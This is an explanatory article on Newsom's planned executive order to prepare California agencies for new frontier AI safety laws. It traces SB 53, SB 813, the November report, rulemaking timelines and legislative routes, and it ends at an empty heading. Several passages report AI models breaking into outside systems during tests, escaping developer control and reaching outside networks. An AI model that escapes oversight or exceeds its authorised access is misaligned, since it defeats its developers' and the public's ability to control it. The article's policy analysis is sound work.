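# Governor Newsom's planned executive order to prepare California for new AI safety laws

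## What Newsom announced and the laws it builds on

On 1 December 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom said he would issue an executive order the following week so that state agencies could start preparing for AI safety laws that did not yet exist. An executive order is a written instruction to the agencies a governor controls, not a statute, so any new duty for AI companies would still have to come from the Legislature. California's rules matter well beyond the state because so much of the AI industry is based there. According to Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are in California. OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in San Francisco.

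Newsom was speaking at an event that the news outlet Politico held in that city. Kate Wolffe covered it for CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom that follows state government, in *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026), which the Lost Coast Outpost also carried. Newsom said the order would let agencies "fast-track their administrative work" and "hit the ground running on implementation" of laws that he thought could pass in the next few months. He also spoke of "amplifying" the newly drafted bills, a vague term. Wolffe reported no particular agency, task or sum of money. When the story appeared on 2 December, Newsom had not yet signed the order, and the public knew nothing of its contents beyond those remarks.

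Newsom said four lawmakers had drafted the bills, drawing on an 85-page report that his administration had released in November, but he did not name the lawmakers. Wolffe pointed to two state senators with similar proposals. Josh Becker wants a law to pace AI development, and Jerry McNerney wants state safety standards and mandatory safety evaluations. On 7 December, the day the new Legislature was sworn in, lawmakers introduced a package that would create safety standards, require emergency shutdown plans and put a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). The subjects closely match those of the November report, so these are probably the bills Newsom had in mind.

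The timing is odd because Newsom leaves office in early January 2027. His elected successor, Xavier Becerra, who broadly supports the same agenda, will carry out whatever passes. Asked whether the order was meant to steer the next administration, Newsom bristled, saying that he was doing his job running his own and that "there's no time to waste."

### From a veto to a statute

The laws behind the announcement go back to SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco that the Legislature passed in 2024 and Newsom vetoed on 29 September of that year. According to the Techstrong.ai article *California Takes Another Crack at Regulating AI*, the bill would have made developers test large models for specific dangers, particularly models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year and build in a way to shut a model down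 completely, which the press called a "kill switch".

In his veto message, Newsom objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to regulate. He argued that a rule aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, more specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, while it applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model. He wanted rules based on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading.

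Two years after vetoing a bill that included a kill switch, Newsom asked his agencies to look at one. Jeanne Kuang of CalMatters called this a "change of tune" in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026). That is fair given the veto, but his written objections had been about coverage and evidence, not audits or kill switches as such. The objection about coverage applies about as well to the law he did sign.

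Along with the veto, Newsom convened a group of researchers to study the most advanced AI models and propose guardrails for them. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, led the group. The governor's office (2025) released its 52-page report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), on 17 June 2025. The group warned that without safeguards powerful AI could cause "severe and, in some cases, potentially irreversible harms". It offered lawmakers principles rather than a draft bill, and emphasized transparency and evidence that outsiders could check.

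Carnegie has since published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a long guide to putting those principles into practice. The guide traces the phrase in its title to the 2025 report and describes the timing problem the approach was meant to ease. AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in bad policy, while late ones may leave people exposed to serious harm. Under the proposed approach, companies, which hold most of the technical expertise, would design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and public bodies would have the means to check their claims.

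Wiener turned this into a new bill, SB 53, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after the veto. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the bill. Two of the changes still matter. The version before the Assembly in July 2025 would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but under the signed act only the Legislature can change it. The July version would also have protected contractors as well as employees who report dangers, while the act's new whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents.

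### What SB 53 requires

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. The Legislative Analyst's Office, the Legislature's nonpartisan fiscal adviser, says the law's requirements largely involve public reporting, and the text of the law supports that description.

*Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained using more than 10^26 operations, or a hundred trillion trillion elementary calculations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward). Anyone who has trained such a model, or has begun to, is a frontier developer. The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

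The main duty of a large frontier developer is to write a "frontier AI framework", publish it on its website and follow it. The framework must explain how the company handles ten matters, including deciding when a model has become capable enough to be dangerous, responding when one has, using outside assessors, protecting unreleased models from theft, and managing the risks of using its own models internally. The company must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

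The act defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The act therefore does not cover a chatbot that gives one person terrible medical advice.

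A frontier developer of any size must publish a transparency report before or when it makes a new frontier model available. The report gives fairly basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and the restrictions on it. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

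Some information goes only to the state. Large developers send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. All frontier developers report critical safety incidents to the same office. Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

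Only the Attorney General can sue for the act's civil penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. For a company that just meets the revenue threshold, that is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue per violation. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller company that trains a frontier model has duties under the act but does not face this fine. Whistleblowers can bring their own cases against either kind of company. The strongest provision is probably the rule that a large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, which turns a voluntary promise into something like a legal obligation.

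SB 53 relies much more on trusting AI developers than on verifying what they do. Each company writes its own safety commitments, and the law sets no minimum level of safety and requires no state approval before a release. A developer must describe its approach to using outside assessors but doesn't have to use them. State officials have no power under the act to test a model or order a company to switch one off.

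The computing threshold has also quickly become outdated. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote that the company used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art. A developer needs only one model above the threshold to count as a frontier developer, so Anthropic is presumably still covered. But the framework, transparency reports and incident reporting apply to frontier models, so a model below the threshold is exempt from all three, however capable it is. Newsom made much the same criticism of SB 1047. SB 53's drafters did foresee the problem, and the law requires the state's Department of Technology to advise the Legislature by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, on whether to update the definitions.

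### The November report

Over the summer of 2026, several companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during tests. Kuang reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in AI development and that other industry leaders endorsed the call. In September, Newsom signed two laws on outside scrutiny of AI. SB 813 covers independent verification organizations, which are state-approved bodies that assess AI for safety risks, and AB 1405 covers a state registry of AI auditors. Then, on 18 September, he issued the order, which sped up work on both laws and commissioned recommendations for going further.

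Those recommendations appear in *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, the 85-page report that Newsom released on 18 November and that the four lawmakers used. Khari Johnson of CalMatters, in *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), credits the report to a panel of experts, while the governor's office, in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), says that the California Government Operations Agency (GovOps) developed it in consultation with the panel and Cal OES. The office's account fits the September order, which gave the job to GovOps. If it is right, an agency that would have to run much of the new system also helped design it.

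The panel had four members. Alondra Nelson, of the Institute for Advanced Study, ran the White House science office for a time under President Biden. Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who studies the governance of science and technology, has advised the federal government's AI Safety Institute. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins works on AI alignment and the design of legal and regulatory systems for AI. Jason Goldman, an early product leader at Google and Twitter, was the first White House chief digital officer.

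GovOps recommends that the state, rather than companies, set baseline safety standards, and that state-licensed independent organizations test models during training, development and deployment. In an emergency, the state could order a company to shut down a model immediately, and developers of large systems would have to show in advance that they can do so. Companies would have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours, instead of the 15 days SB 53 generally allows. The state could cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs more capable successors with little or no human input, and developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development.

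Most of the recommendations would give the state its own standards and people to check compliance, both of which SB 53 lacks. Some would restore parts of earlier bills. Johnson says the recommendations include whistleblower protection for contractors, which was in SB 53 until the late amendments, and money for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research. The California Legislature first wrote CalCompute into SB 1047. SB 53 kept it, but only on condition that lawmakers found the money. GovOps now suggests funding it with a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay their auditors.

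Not all industry reaction was hostile. Cuéllar, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, who had helped lead the 2025 expert group, said the company was encouraged to see the report advance the discussion of independent evaluation.

It is less clear how many companies the new standards would cover. The governor's office describes standards that "all AI companies must follow". Taken literally, that would remove SB 53's thresholds and address Newsom's 2024 complaint. It would also cover many small firms that the Legislature deliberately exempted in 2025, when it stated in SB 53 that it wanted to avoid burdening companies behind the frontier. The press release is not a reliable guide to how the bills will define covered companies, and legislators will have to decide whether to keep the thresholds or cover every company.

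## Preparing state agencies before a law exists

Newsom's new order was still only a plan when the Lost Coast Outpost reported on it, so the best guide to what it might contain is the September order, which deals with much the same subject. The September order is also a small precedent for preparing before a law takes effect. Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September, and by 18 September he had given GovOps dates for carrying them out, although California laws signed in the fall ordinarily take effect the following 1 January. The planned order would go further, because the Legislature has not passed the new bills.

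### The September order as a model

The order, as published by the State of California, contains three instructions, all to GovOps. By 16 November 2026, the agency had to send the governor the recommendations that became the November report. By 1 May 2027, it must develop and post the application requirements, procedures and criteria for independent verification organizations. By 1 December 2027, it must create the registry of AI auditors, set the fees, open a channel for reporting misconduct, and start issuing registration numbers.

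Newsom's order sets earlier deadlines for the two auditing laws than the Legislature did. The enacted text of SB 813 gives GovOps until 1 January 2028 for the criteria (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), and the order's deadline is eight months earlier. The text of AB 1405, the registry law, sets a deadline of 1 January 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026), and the order's deadline is 13 months earlier. The order's dates don't conflict with the statutes, which set the latest date for setting up each system and let the agency finish sooner.

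But Newsom did not move the deadline for auditors to register. From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone who has not registered from selling or carrying out the audits it covers. The governor can't bring that date forward because the duty falls on private firms. If GovOps opens the registry on 1 December 2027, registration will presumably be optional for the first 13 months.

The third instruction covered four possible changes to the law:

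- requiring large frontier developers to have independent verification organizations on site in their labs for periodic audits
- requiring independent verification of the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies file
- requiring a kill switch for frontier models, with continuing outside checks that it works
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to take in a range of cases where developers lose control of a model.

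Newsom asked only whether these changes were feasible and likely to work. He could hardly have done more, since each would put new duties on companies. SB 813 even states that it does not require any developer to hire a verification organization.

GovOps had 59 days to produce the recommendations. The governor's office named the outside experts within five days, in *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026), and released the finished report two days after the submission deadline. So an order can get substantial policy work out of an agency in two months, at least when the work is advice.

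The order includes a standard disclaimer that it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the state, its agencies or its employees. Neither an AI company nor a safety group can therefore sue over the order if GovOps misses the May deadline. Only the governor, who by then will be Becerra, can hold the agency to that date. The Legislature's deadlines are firmer, because people with a sufficient interest can generally ask a California court to order an agency to do what a statute plainly requires.

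### What a governor can and cannot order

Article V of the California Constitution gives the governor the supreme executive power and the duty to see that the law is faithfully executed. The governor can therefore tell the agencies under the governor's control, including GovOps and Cal OES, what to work on and how fast. Voters separately elect the Attorney General, who enforces SB 53, so the governor can use an executive order to ask that office to prepare but can't manage its work.

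Article III of the state constitution bars each branch of government from exercising another's powers unless the constitution allows it, and under Article IV the Legislature can make law only by statute. An executive order therefore can't create a general duty for private companies. Newsom's other orders on AI are consistent with this limit. In May he directed the state to prepare workers and small businesses for economic disruption from AI, according to *Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order to prepare workers and businesses* (2026), a release from his office. New duties for employers came from the Legislature. *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), another release, lists the bills he signed on 30 September, including one that bars employers from relying only on AI when they discipline or fire someone.

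The state can influence companies indirectly by attaching conditions to what it buys from them. In his order of 30 March 2026, Newsom told his administration to protect civil rights and privacy when it buys and uses AI. He could do something similar for safety, for instance by having agencies prefer suppliers that accept outside testing. This would influence companies only while they want the state's business.

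Funding is a stricter limit, because Article XVI of the state constitution allows money to leave the treasury only through an appropriation made by law. A governor can reassign employees whose salaries the budget already covers and spend within existing programs, but can't give an agency a new budget by executive order.

During a budget crisis, Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger ordered unpaid days off for state workers before the Legislature had acted. In *Professional Engineers in California Government v. Schwarzenegger* (2010), the California Supreme Court found that he lacked the authority to impose them on his own, but it upheld the program because the Legislature had later cut the pay budget to match. The case concerned employment rather than regulation, so the parallel is loose, but it suggests how much an order issued ahead of legislation depends on what lawmakers do afterwards.

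The main exception is a declared emergency. The state's Emergency Services Act lets a governor issue orders with the force of law and suspend some statutes. A state appeals court upheld that broad power in 2021, in a case about Newsom's pandemic orders. Newsom issued the September order under his ordinary authority, without declaring an emergency. Unless he takes a very different approach in December, the new order won't substitute for a statute.

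### How California makes a rule

A statute on AI safety would probably leave much of the detail to regulations, which are rules written by agencies that have the force of law. Agencies must follow California's Administrative Procedure Act when they write these rules, unless a statute expressly exempts a rule from some or all of the Act, according to BillTrack50's *California Regulatory Process*. AB 1405 contains no exemption, so GovOps must follow the normal procedure if it adopts regulations under that law.

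The procedure runs as follows.

1. The agency prepares. DCC's *How regulations are made*, a guide from the Department of Cannabis Control, includes research, drafting, talks with interested parties and an estimate of the economic effects. If the effects exceed $50 million in a year, the agency must write a fuller economic assessment and send it to the Department of Finance at least 60 days before giving notice. Otherwise this stage has no general time limit, and internal approvals can add to it. In *Regulatory Process*, the state board that licenses speech therapists and hearing-aid dispensers describes needing the approval of its parent agency before it can go on.

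2. The Office of Administrative Law (OAL), which reviews state regulations, publishes a notice in a weekly register that comes out on Fridays. The agency posts the proposed text and its reasons online. According to the Office of Administrative Law's *Why do agencies adopt regulations?*, the agency then has one year to finish and send the completed file back.

3. The public has at least 45 days to comment in writing. The agency must summarize the objections and recommendations it receives and respond to them.

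4. The agency revises the text. If it changes the meaning of a provision, it must give further notice and another chance to comment, a requirement that CDII's *The Rulemaking Process* (2024), a set of slides from the state's Center for Data Insights and Innovation, also sets out. The extra period is at least 15 days if the change is closely related to the original proposal. A bigger departure means starting again with a new notice.

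5. OAL has 30 working days, or about six weeks, to approve or reject the rule. Micheli (2022), in *OAL's Disapproval Process for Regulations*, explains that it may reject a rule only for failing one of six statutory standards, and that a rule counts as approved if OAL lets the time run out. The standards include clarity, necessity and authority, which means that some law actually empowers the agency to make the rule.

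6. OAL files the approved rule with the Secretary of State. Most rules then take effect on the next of four quarterly dates, which are 1 January, 1 April, 1 July and 1 October. A rule needs about a month between filing and the quarterly date, or it waits for the one after. A statute can set a different date, and an agency can ask for an earlier one if it shows good cause.

The emergency route is far quicker. The agency gives five working days' notice and submits the rule, and OAL then has 10 calendar days to decide, according to its guide *What is the Administrative Procedure Act (APA)?* The rule can last for 180 days, and the agency can renew it twice for 90 days each. The agency is supposed to complete the regular procedure in that time. To use this route, it must show that it needs to act immediately to avoid serious harm, and neither convenience nor speculation is enough. That standard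 could be hard to meet for AI safety rules, since much of the case for them concerns harms that have not happened yet. Lawmakers can avoid this problem by stating in the statute that rules made under it count as emergency rules, as they have done for other programs.

It is less clear how much of this applies to the criteria GovOps must publish under SB 813. The enacted text doesn't mention the Administrative Procedure Act, but a standard that an agency applies generally normally counts as a regulation, whatever the agency calls it. If the Act applies, Newsom's date of 1 May 2027 leaves very little time, because the minimum comment and review periods alone take about three months and SB 813 will have been in effect for only four months.

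### What agencies can do before the bills pass

Nearly all the preparation work can start before a law exists, because it requires staff and information rather than legal power over anyone. GovOps can assign people to the work and fill vacancies that already have funding. It can also compare existing safety standards, draft rules and forms, and estimate the cost of compliance. Cal OES could draft a new incident form and test it with companies that volunteer.

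SB 813 already requires some of this work. GovOps must study existing standards from governments, standards bodies, auditors and AI companies, and convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These groups could also discuss the standards in the new bills at little extra cost. This is probably the safest kind of preparation for the agencies, because they will need the results even if every new bill fails.

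Early workshops are also an ordinary part of rulemaking in California. The *California rulemaking process overview chart* from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, shows the state's privacy agency inviting preliminary comments before it gives formal notice. But such workshops don't replace the later comment period. The agency's duty to respond covers comments on the proposed text, and companies may well repeat arguments they made at a workshop.

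Agencies can't begin the formal rulemaking procedure until a bill becomes law, because the notice must identify the law that authorizes the rule. An agency that skipped the procedure and enforced its draft as "guidance" would violate the Administrative Procedure Act, and companies could challenge it. Agencies also need a statute before they can demand information that current law doesn't require, charge new fees, fine a company or order it to shut down a model.

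Senator Becker's bill would limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving AI labs devote to recursive self-improvement, and Cal OES would adjust the limits every quarter, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). Cal OES could start now on a method for calculating the limits and find specialists to run it. But until the bill passes, it can't require the labs to provide the figures the method would need, so it would have to develop the method using published estimates or whatever the labs chose to share.

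### How much time early work could save

Suppose that a law requiring state safety standards takes effect on 1 April 2027. The agency needs eight months to prepare a rule and twelve weeks to deal with comments, including a second comment period, and OAL uses all of its 30 working days. The dates below illustrate three cases and are not a forecast: an agency that waits for the law, one that starts on 14 December 2026 and needs the full eight months, and one that has its draft ready on the day the law takes effect.

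| Stage | Starts when the law takes effect | Starts 14 December 2026 | Draft ready by 1 April 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAL publishes the notice | 3 December 2027 | 13 August 2027 | 16 April 2027 |
| Comment period closes | 18 January 2028 | 27 September 2027 | 1 June 2027 |
| Agency submits the final rule | 11 April 2028 | 20 December 2027 | 24 August 2027 |
| OAL's review period ends | 23 May 2028 | 1 February 2028 | 6 October 2027 |
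| Rule takes effect | 1 July 2028 | 1 April 2028 | 1 January 2028 |
| Time saved | none | 3 months | 6 months |

The time saved can't be much longer than the head start, which is only three and a half months, from mid-December to the beginning of April. To save six months, the agency would have to do eight months of work in that time or have started already. It's plausible that GovOps has started, since it has been working on these questions since September. But turning a report's recommendation into regulatory text still takes a lot of work, and I don't expect the agency to have a complete draft on the first day.

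Because rules take effect on quarterly dates, an agency that finishes a few weeks earlier may gain three months or nothing, depending on whether its rule meets an earlier filing cutoff. In the slowest case above, OAL files the rule about a week before the cutoff, so a short delay would push the effective date from July to October 2028.

Early work matters most if lawmakers allow emergency rules. An agency with a draft ready could give notice on 1 April 2027, submit the rule a week later and have it in force by about 19 April. An agency that began drafting on 1 April would need until about December, so early drafting could save up to eight months. A clause in the bill allowing emergency rules might therefore speed up the rules more than anything Newsom can put in the order, although the public would have far less time to find mistakes.

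### What could go wrong

The most obvious risk is that the bills change. The package KTVU reported gives agencies proposals to work from, but legislators can amend them until the final votes. The first version in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) had the Attorney General choose private bodies to certify AI models and offered developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits. Later versions gave the work to a new state commission. The Legislature finally gave it to GovOps and dropped both the commission and the legal protection.

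An agency that had prepared early for SB 813 could easily have wasted its effort. The California Assembly's *SB 813*, a committee analysis of a version of the bill that included a commission, describes a "minimum compliance standard" and a more demanding "advanced safety standard", but the enacted law has neither. Even GovBuddy's summary, which it marked as verified on 15 September, still described the commission, although the law's text directly below did not include one. But some work would have remained useful, such as preparing for rules on conflicts of interest, which were in both the first and last versions. Agencies would do well to start with matters like these and leave licensing forms and organization charts until the bills are settled.

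Money may be the more serious problem. SB 813 came with no appropriation. AB 1405 lets GovOps charge auditors fees, but the agency can spend them only after the Legislature appropriates them, and it has to build the registry before many auditors will pay to be on it. GovOps estimated that an earlier version of AB 1405 would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). That version differed from the final law, so the figure is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the new bills, which would add safety standards and shutdown plans, will need much more than spare staff time.

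The governor must propose a budget by 10 January, but the new fiscal year doesn't start until 1 July. Unless lawmakers provide money sooner, agencies will have to do the early work with existing resources, while GovOps is also trying to meet the May deadline for SB 813. A second order that adds deadlines but no money could slow work on the first.

Finally, a new governor can amend or rescind a predecessor's executive order without asking the Legislature. This applies even to the order Newsom's office announced on 30 September, "permanently" declaring that California would call artificial intelligence "artificial intelligence". Becerra has called the November report "a starting point that I will build on", so he seems more likely to change the deadlines than to abandon the work. If he did withdraw the September order, GovOps would still have to meet the Legislature's dates of 1 January 2028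 and 1 January 2029. The planned order has no statutory deadlines behind it until the new bills pass.

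## Passing the bills and bringing them into force

Newsom is very unlikely to sign the bills he wants state agencies to prepare for. The new Legislature first met on 7 December 2026, and the California Constitution normally bars committees from hearing a bill until the 31st day after its introduction. The earliest normal hearing date is therefore 7 January 2027, three days after Becerra becomes governor. When the new laws take effect will depend on the route lawmakers choose, and the fastest routes need a two-thirds vote.

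### The bills so far

Focal News has published the most detailed account of a bill so far, covering Senator Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which deals with self-improving AI. Becker, a Democrat from Menlo Park, introduced it on 7 December. Its sponsors are Attorney General Rob Bonta and two advocacy groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project. In California, a bill's sponsors are people or groups outside the legislature who promote it and often help write it. Bonta's support should help Becker, because he already enforces SB 53 and can tell lawmakers where it falls short.

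Becker had been promoting the idea since at least 20 October, the date of a press release about the bill that the Lost Coast Outpost story links to. His video page, *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers*, is dated 4 December. Both only announced the bill, because the Legislature that will consider it did not exist until 7 December. Newsom released the November report four weeks after the press release, so if Becker is one of the four lawmakers who Newsom said had drawn on the report, he had already chosen his subject by then.

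Senator Jerry McNerney, a Democrat from Pleasanton, wrote SB 813, the law on independent verification organizations. He argued in *Legislature Approves McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that California had to take the lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling to do so". He now proposes state safety standards and mandatory evaluations.

On 7 December KTVU reported on what lawmakers called a "landmark legislative package". Its original headline, *California senator introduces 'landmark' AI bills* (2026), referred to one senator, but the station changed this to "senators" later that day. The story's web address mentions two bills, which would fit Becker's proposal and McNerney's, with McNerney's presumably covering the standards and perhaps the shutdown plans. The other two of Newsom's four lawmakers would then have no bill of their own. They may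 be co-authors or may introduce bills later, since the deadline for new bills normally falls in February.

California restarts its bill numbers with each two-year Legislature, so the new SB 53 and SB 813 will almost certainly be unrelated to the AI laws with the same numbers.

From January, each Senate bill must pass committees and a floor vote in the Senate, then in the Assembly. A bill that costs the state money usually also has to pass an appropriations committee in each house. SB 53 took from 7 January to 13 September 2025 to pass both houses. At that pace, the new bills would reach Becerra in September 2027, well after the "next few months" that Newsom mentioned.

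### When a new law would take effect

Newsom said that ideally the Legislature would pass the bills in a special session, which the governor calls on a stated subject. According to the CalMatters story in the Lost Coast Outpost, this would let them take effect immediately, but under Article IV, section 8 of the state constitution they would also need an urgency clause, which requires a two-thirds vote in each house. Without one, a law passed in a special session takes effect on the 91st day after the session adjourns.

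The table compares the routes for a bill that both houses finish, and Becerra signs, on 1 March 2027.

| Route | Votes needed in the 80-seat Assembly | Votes needed in the 40-seat Senate | Wait before the first hearing | Takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular session, ordinary bill | 41 | 21 | 30 days | 1 January 2028 |
| Regular session, urgency clause | 54 | 27 | 30 days | 1 March 2027 |
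| Special session, no urgency clause | 41 | 21 | none | 31 May 2027, if the session also ends on 1 March |
| Special session, urgency clause | 54 | 27 | none | 1 March 2027 |

Some rules apply to every route. Each house must read the bill by title on three separate days, though two-thirds of its members can waive this. The final text must be in print and online for 72 hours before the vote. Only the governor can request an exception, and only in a declared emergency. If the bill reaches the governor during the session, he has 12 days to sign or veto it, and if he does neither, it becomes law. In a regular session, three-quarters of a house's members (60 in the Assembly or 30 in the Senate) can also waive the 30-day wait.

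An ordinary bill takes effect on the first 1 January that comes at least 90 days after its enactment, so a bill that Becerra signs in March 2027 would take effect on the same day as one he signs in September. Passing it in March would give agencies and companies nine months to prepare from the final text. It would also make Newsom's order less important, because a few weeks of agency work on a first draft in December wouldn't add much to that preparation.

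An urgency clause would make early preparation valuable, because companies could have new duties on the day the governor signs. The constitution allows the clause only in laws "necessary for immediate preservation of the public peace, health, or safety", and the bill has to state the facts that create the need. Each house votes on that statement separately from the bill. Lawmakers could cite the lawsuit that Bonta's office filed against OpenAI in November, which alleges that the company failed to secure and monitor tests of its models over the summer. They could also cite 79 other incidents that Bonta says the company has since acknowledged, involving models that escaped control or gained access to outside networks. California courts rarely second-guess the Legislature's judgment that a matter is urgent.

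An urgency statute may not create a public office or change the duties of one. Opponents might cite this rule against an urgency bill that gives the director of Cal OES the power to shut down a model. That argument may well fail, because the Legislature has often used urgency bills to give existing agencies more work. Drafters would still be wise to avoid creating a new AI commissioner in an urgency bill.

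A law's duties may start after the law takes effect. Lawmakers can set a later date for them in the text, as they did in AB 1405, which took effect long before the 2029 deadline for auditors to register. They might use an urgency clause to let agencies begin work immediately and still give companies several months to comply.

A special session saves time, but less than the CalMatters story suggests. In very similar circumstances, Newsom called a special session on gasoline prices that opened on 5 December 2022, also the first day of a new Legislature. Lawmakers passed the resulting bill, which allowed the state to penalize excessive refinery profits, on 27 March 2023, and it took effect on 26 June. An ordinary bill signed on the same day would have taken effect about six months later, but the special session bill still took nearly seven months from the start of the session.

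The date the session ends matters as much as the date of the vote. If lawmakers passed an AI bill on 1 March but kept the special session open until 15 April to argue about a second one, the first bill would take effect on 15 July. A narrow proclamation would reduce the risk of such a delay, because the Legislature can pass laws in a special session only on the subjects the governor names.

### The votes

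Two-thirds is hard to reach because it is counted from all the members of each house, including those who are absent or don't vote. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 but still fell six votes short of what an urgency clause requires.

SB 813 had much more support, passing the Senate by 37 votes to 0, ten votes more than a two-thirds majority requires. But SB 813 is voluntary for AI companies. A mandatory version would be harder to pass, and a limit on how companies use their own computers would probably be harder still.

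Democrats held 60 Assembly seats and 30 Senate seats in the last Legislature. With a similar majority in the new one, they could pass an urgency bill without Republican votes, but they could lose only six of their own in the Assembly and three in the Senate. A small group of moderate Democrats could therefore demand changes in return for their votes. Authors can add an urgency clause late in the process, or remove it if they can't find the votes, so Becker and McNerney don't have to decide now. If they removed it in a regular session, the law wouldn't take effect until January 2028.

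The urgency clause would also exempt the law from a referendum, an advantage that may matter more to the industry than the effective date. Californians can force a referendum on most new laws if, within 90 days of enactment, they collect signatures equal to 5 percent of the votes cast in the last election for governor. The law then stays on hold until a statewide vote, which for a law that Becerra signed in early 2027 would normally be in November 2028.

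In 2023, oil companies qualified a referendum against a law restricting new wells near homes and schools. This suspended the law for more than a year, until the companies withdrew the referendum in June 2024. Large AI companies could easily pay for a signature campaign, but they might not want to spend 2028 defending a referendum in public, particularly after last summer's incidents. Still, a bill passed by a simple majority risks a delay of almost two years, which an urgency bill would avoid.

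Lawmakers could also use a budget "trailer bill", which needs only a simple majority. Article IV, section 12 lets bills connected with the state budget take effect as soon as the governor signs them. The bill has to contain an appropriation, which can be tiny, and the budget bill has to list it. The Legislature regularly uses trailer bills to make policy as well as to spend money. It must pass the budget by 15 June, so an AI safety law could be in force by about the start of July 2027 without Republican votes or a special session. Lawmakers sometimes amend the current year's budget in the spring, which could allow the law to take effect earlier.

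This might be the most practical compromise for Becerra, since the new system needs money anyway. But trailer bills often appear late and get less scrutiny in committee than other bills. Lawmakers would also need to agree on the text by June, because a state appeals court has ruled against naming an empty bill in the budget and writing its contents after the budget has passed.

### From Newsom to Becerra

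Under the constitution, a new governor's term starts on the Monday after 1 January, which in 2027 is 4 January. Until then Newsom has all the powers of the office, including the power to call a special session. He could have called one for 7 December, as he did in 2022, and he could still call one afterwards. The 30-day wait doesn't apply in a special session, so lawmakers who already agreed on a text could pass it in about a week. They would have to reintroduce their bills there, because each session has its own bills.

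Legislators seem very unlikely to agree on something this complicated within a week. Many of them are new, and members normally go home after the opening day until January. The Lost Coast Outpost story therefore describes Becerra as the more likely of the two to call a session, if he decides the state needs one. His spokesperson, Jonathan Underland, did not immediately respond to CalMatters's request for comment.

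Newsom could also call a special session for Becerra to use, since a special session doesn't end when the governor changes. Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger called one on the state's budget crisis on 6 December 2010, four weeks before he left office. His successor, Jerry Brown, issued his own proclamation in January, and lawmakers were still passing bills in that session the following June. But calling the session early would save Becerra only the few minutes it takes to sign a proclamation, so Newsom has little reason to do it unless asked.

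Becerra has been clearer about what he wants to do than about when. *What they are saying* (Governor of California, 2026), a release from Newsom's office, includes his statement on the November report. Becerra said that California had the country's first frontier AI safety law but not yet the strongest, and that this "begins to change in January". He promised to move quickly with the Legislature on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown authority.

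Becerra's list leaves out limits on self-improving AI, the subject of Becker's bill and one of the most striking recommendations in the November report. Of the ideas now before the Legislature, this is the one he has not publicly promised to sign. The omission may mean nothing, since the statement was short and he added that he would "calibrate further where the evidence says we need to". McNerney's proposal does fit the first two items on the list almost exactly.

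Becerra will also choose the people who carry out Newsom's order. The secretary of GovOps and the director of Cal OES serve at the governor's pleasure, and a new governor usually replaces at least some of these officials. The career staff who have worked on AI since September will mostly stay. The risk is that for a few weeks in January and February, they will know what Newsom wanted but have no instructions from a new secretary. Written tasks and deadlines would help them keep working, which is a reasonable justification for issuing an order so late in a term.

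### Arguments over speed and motive

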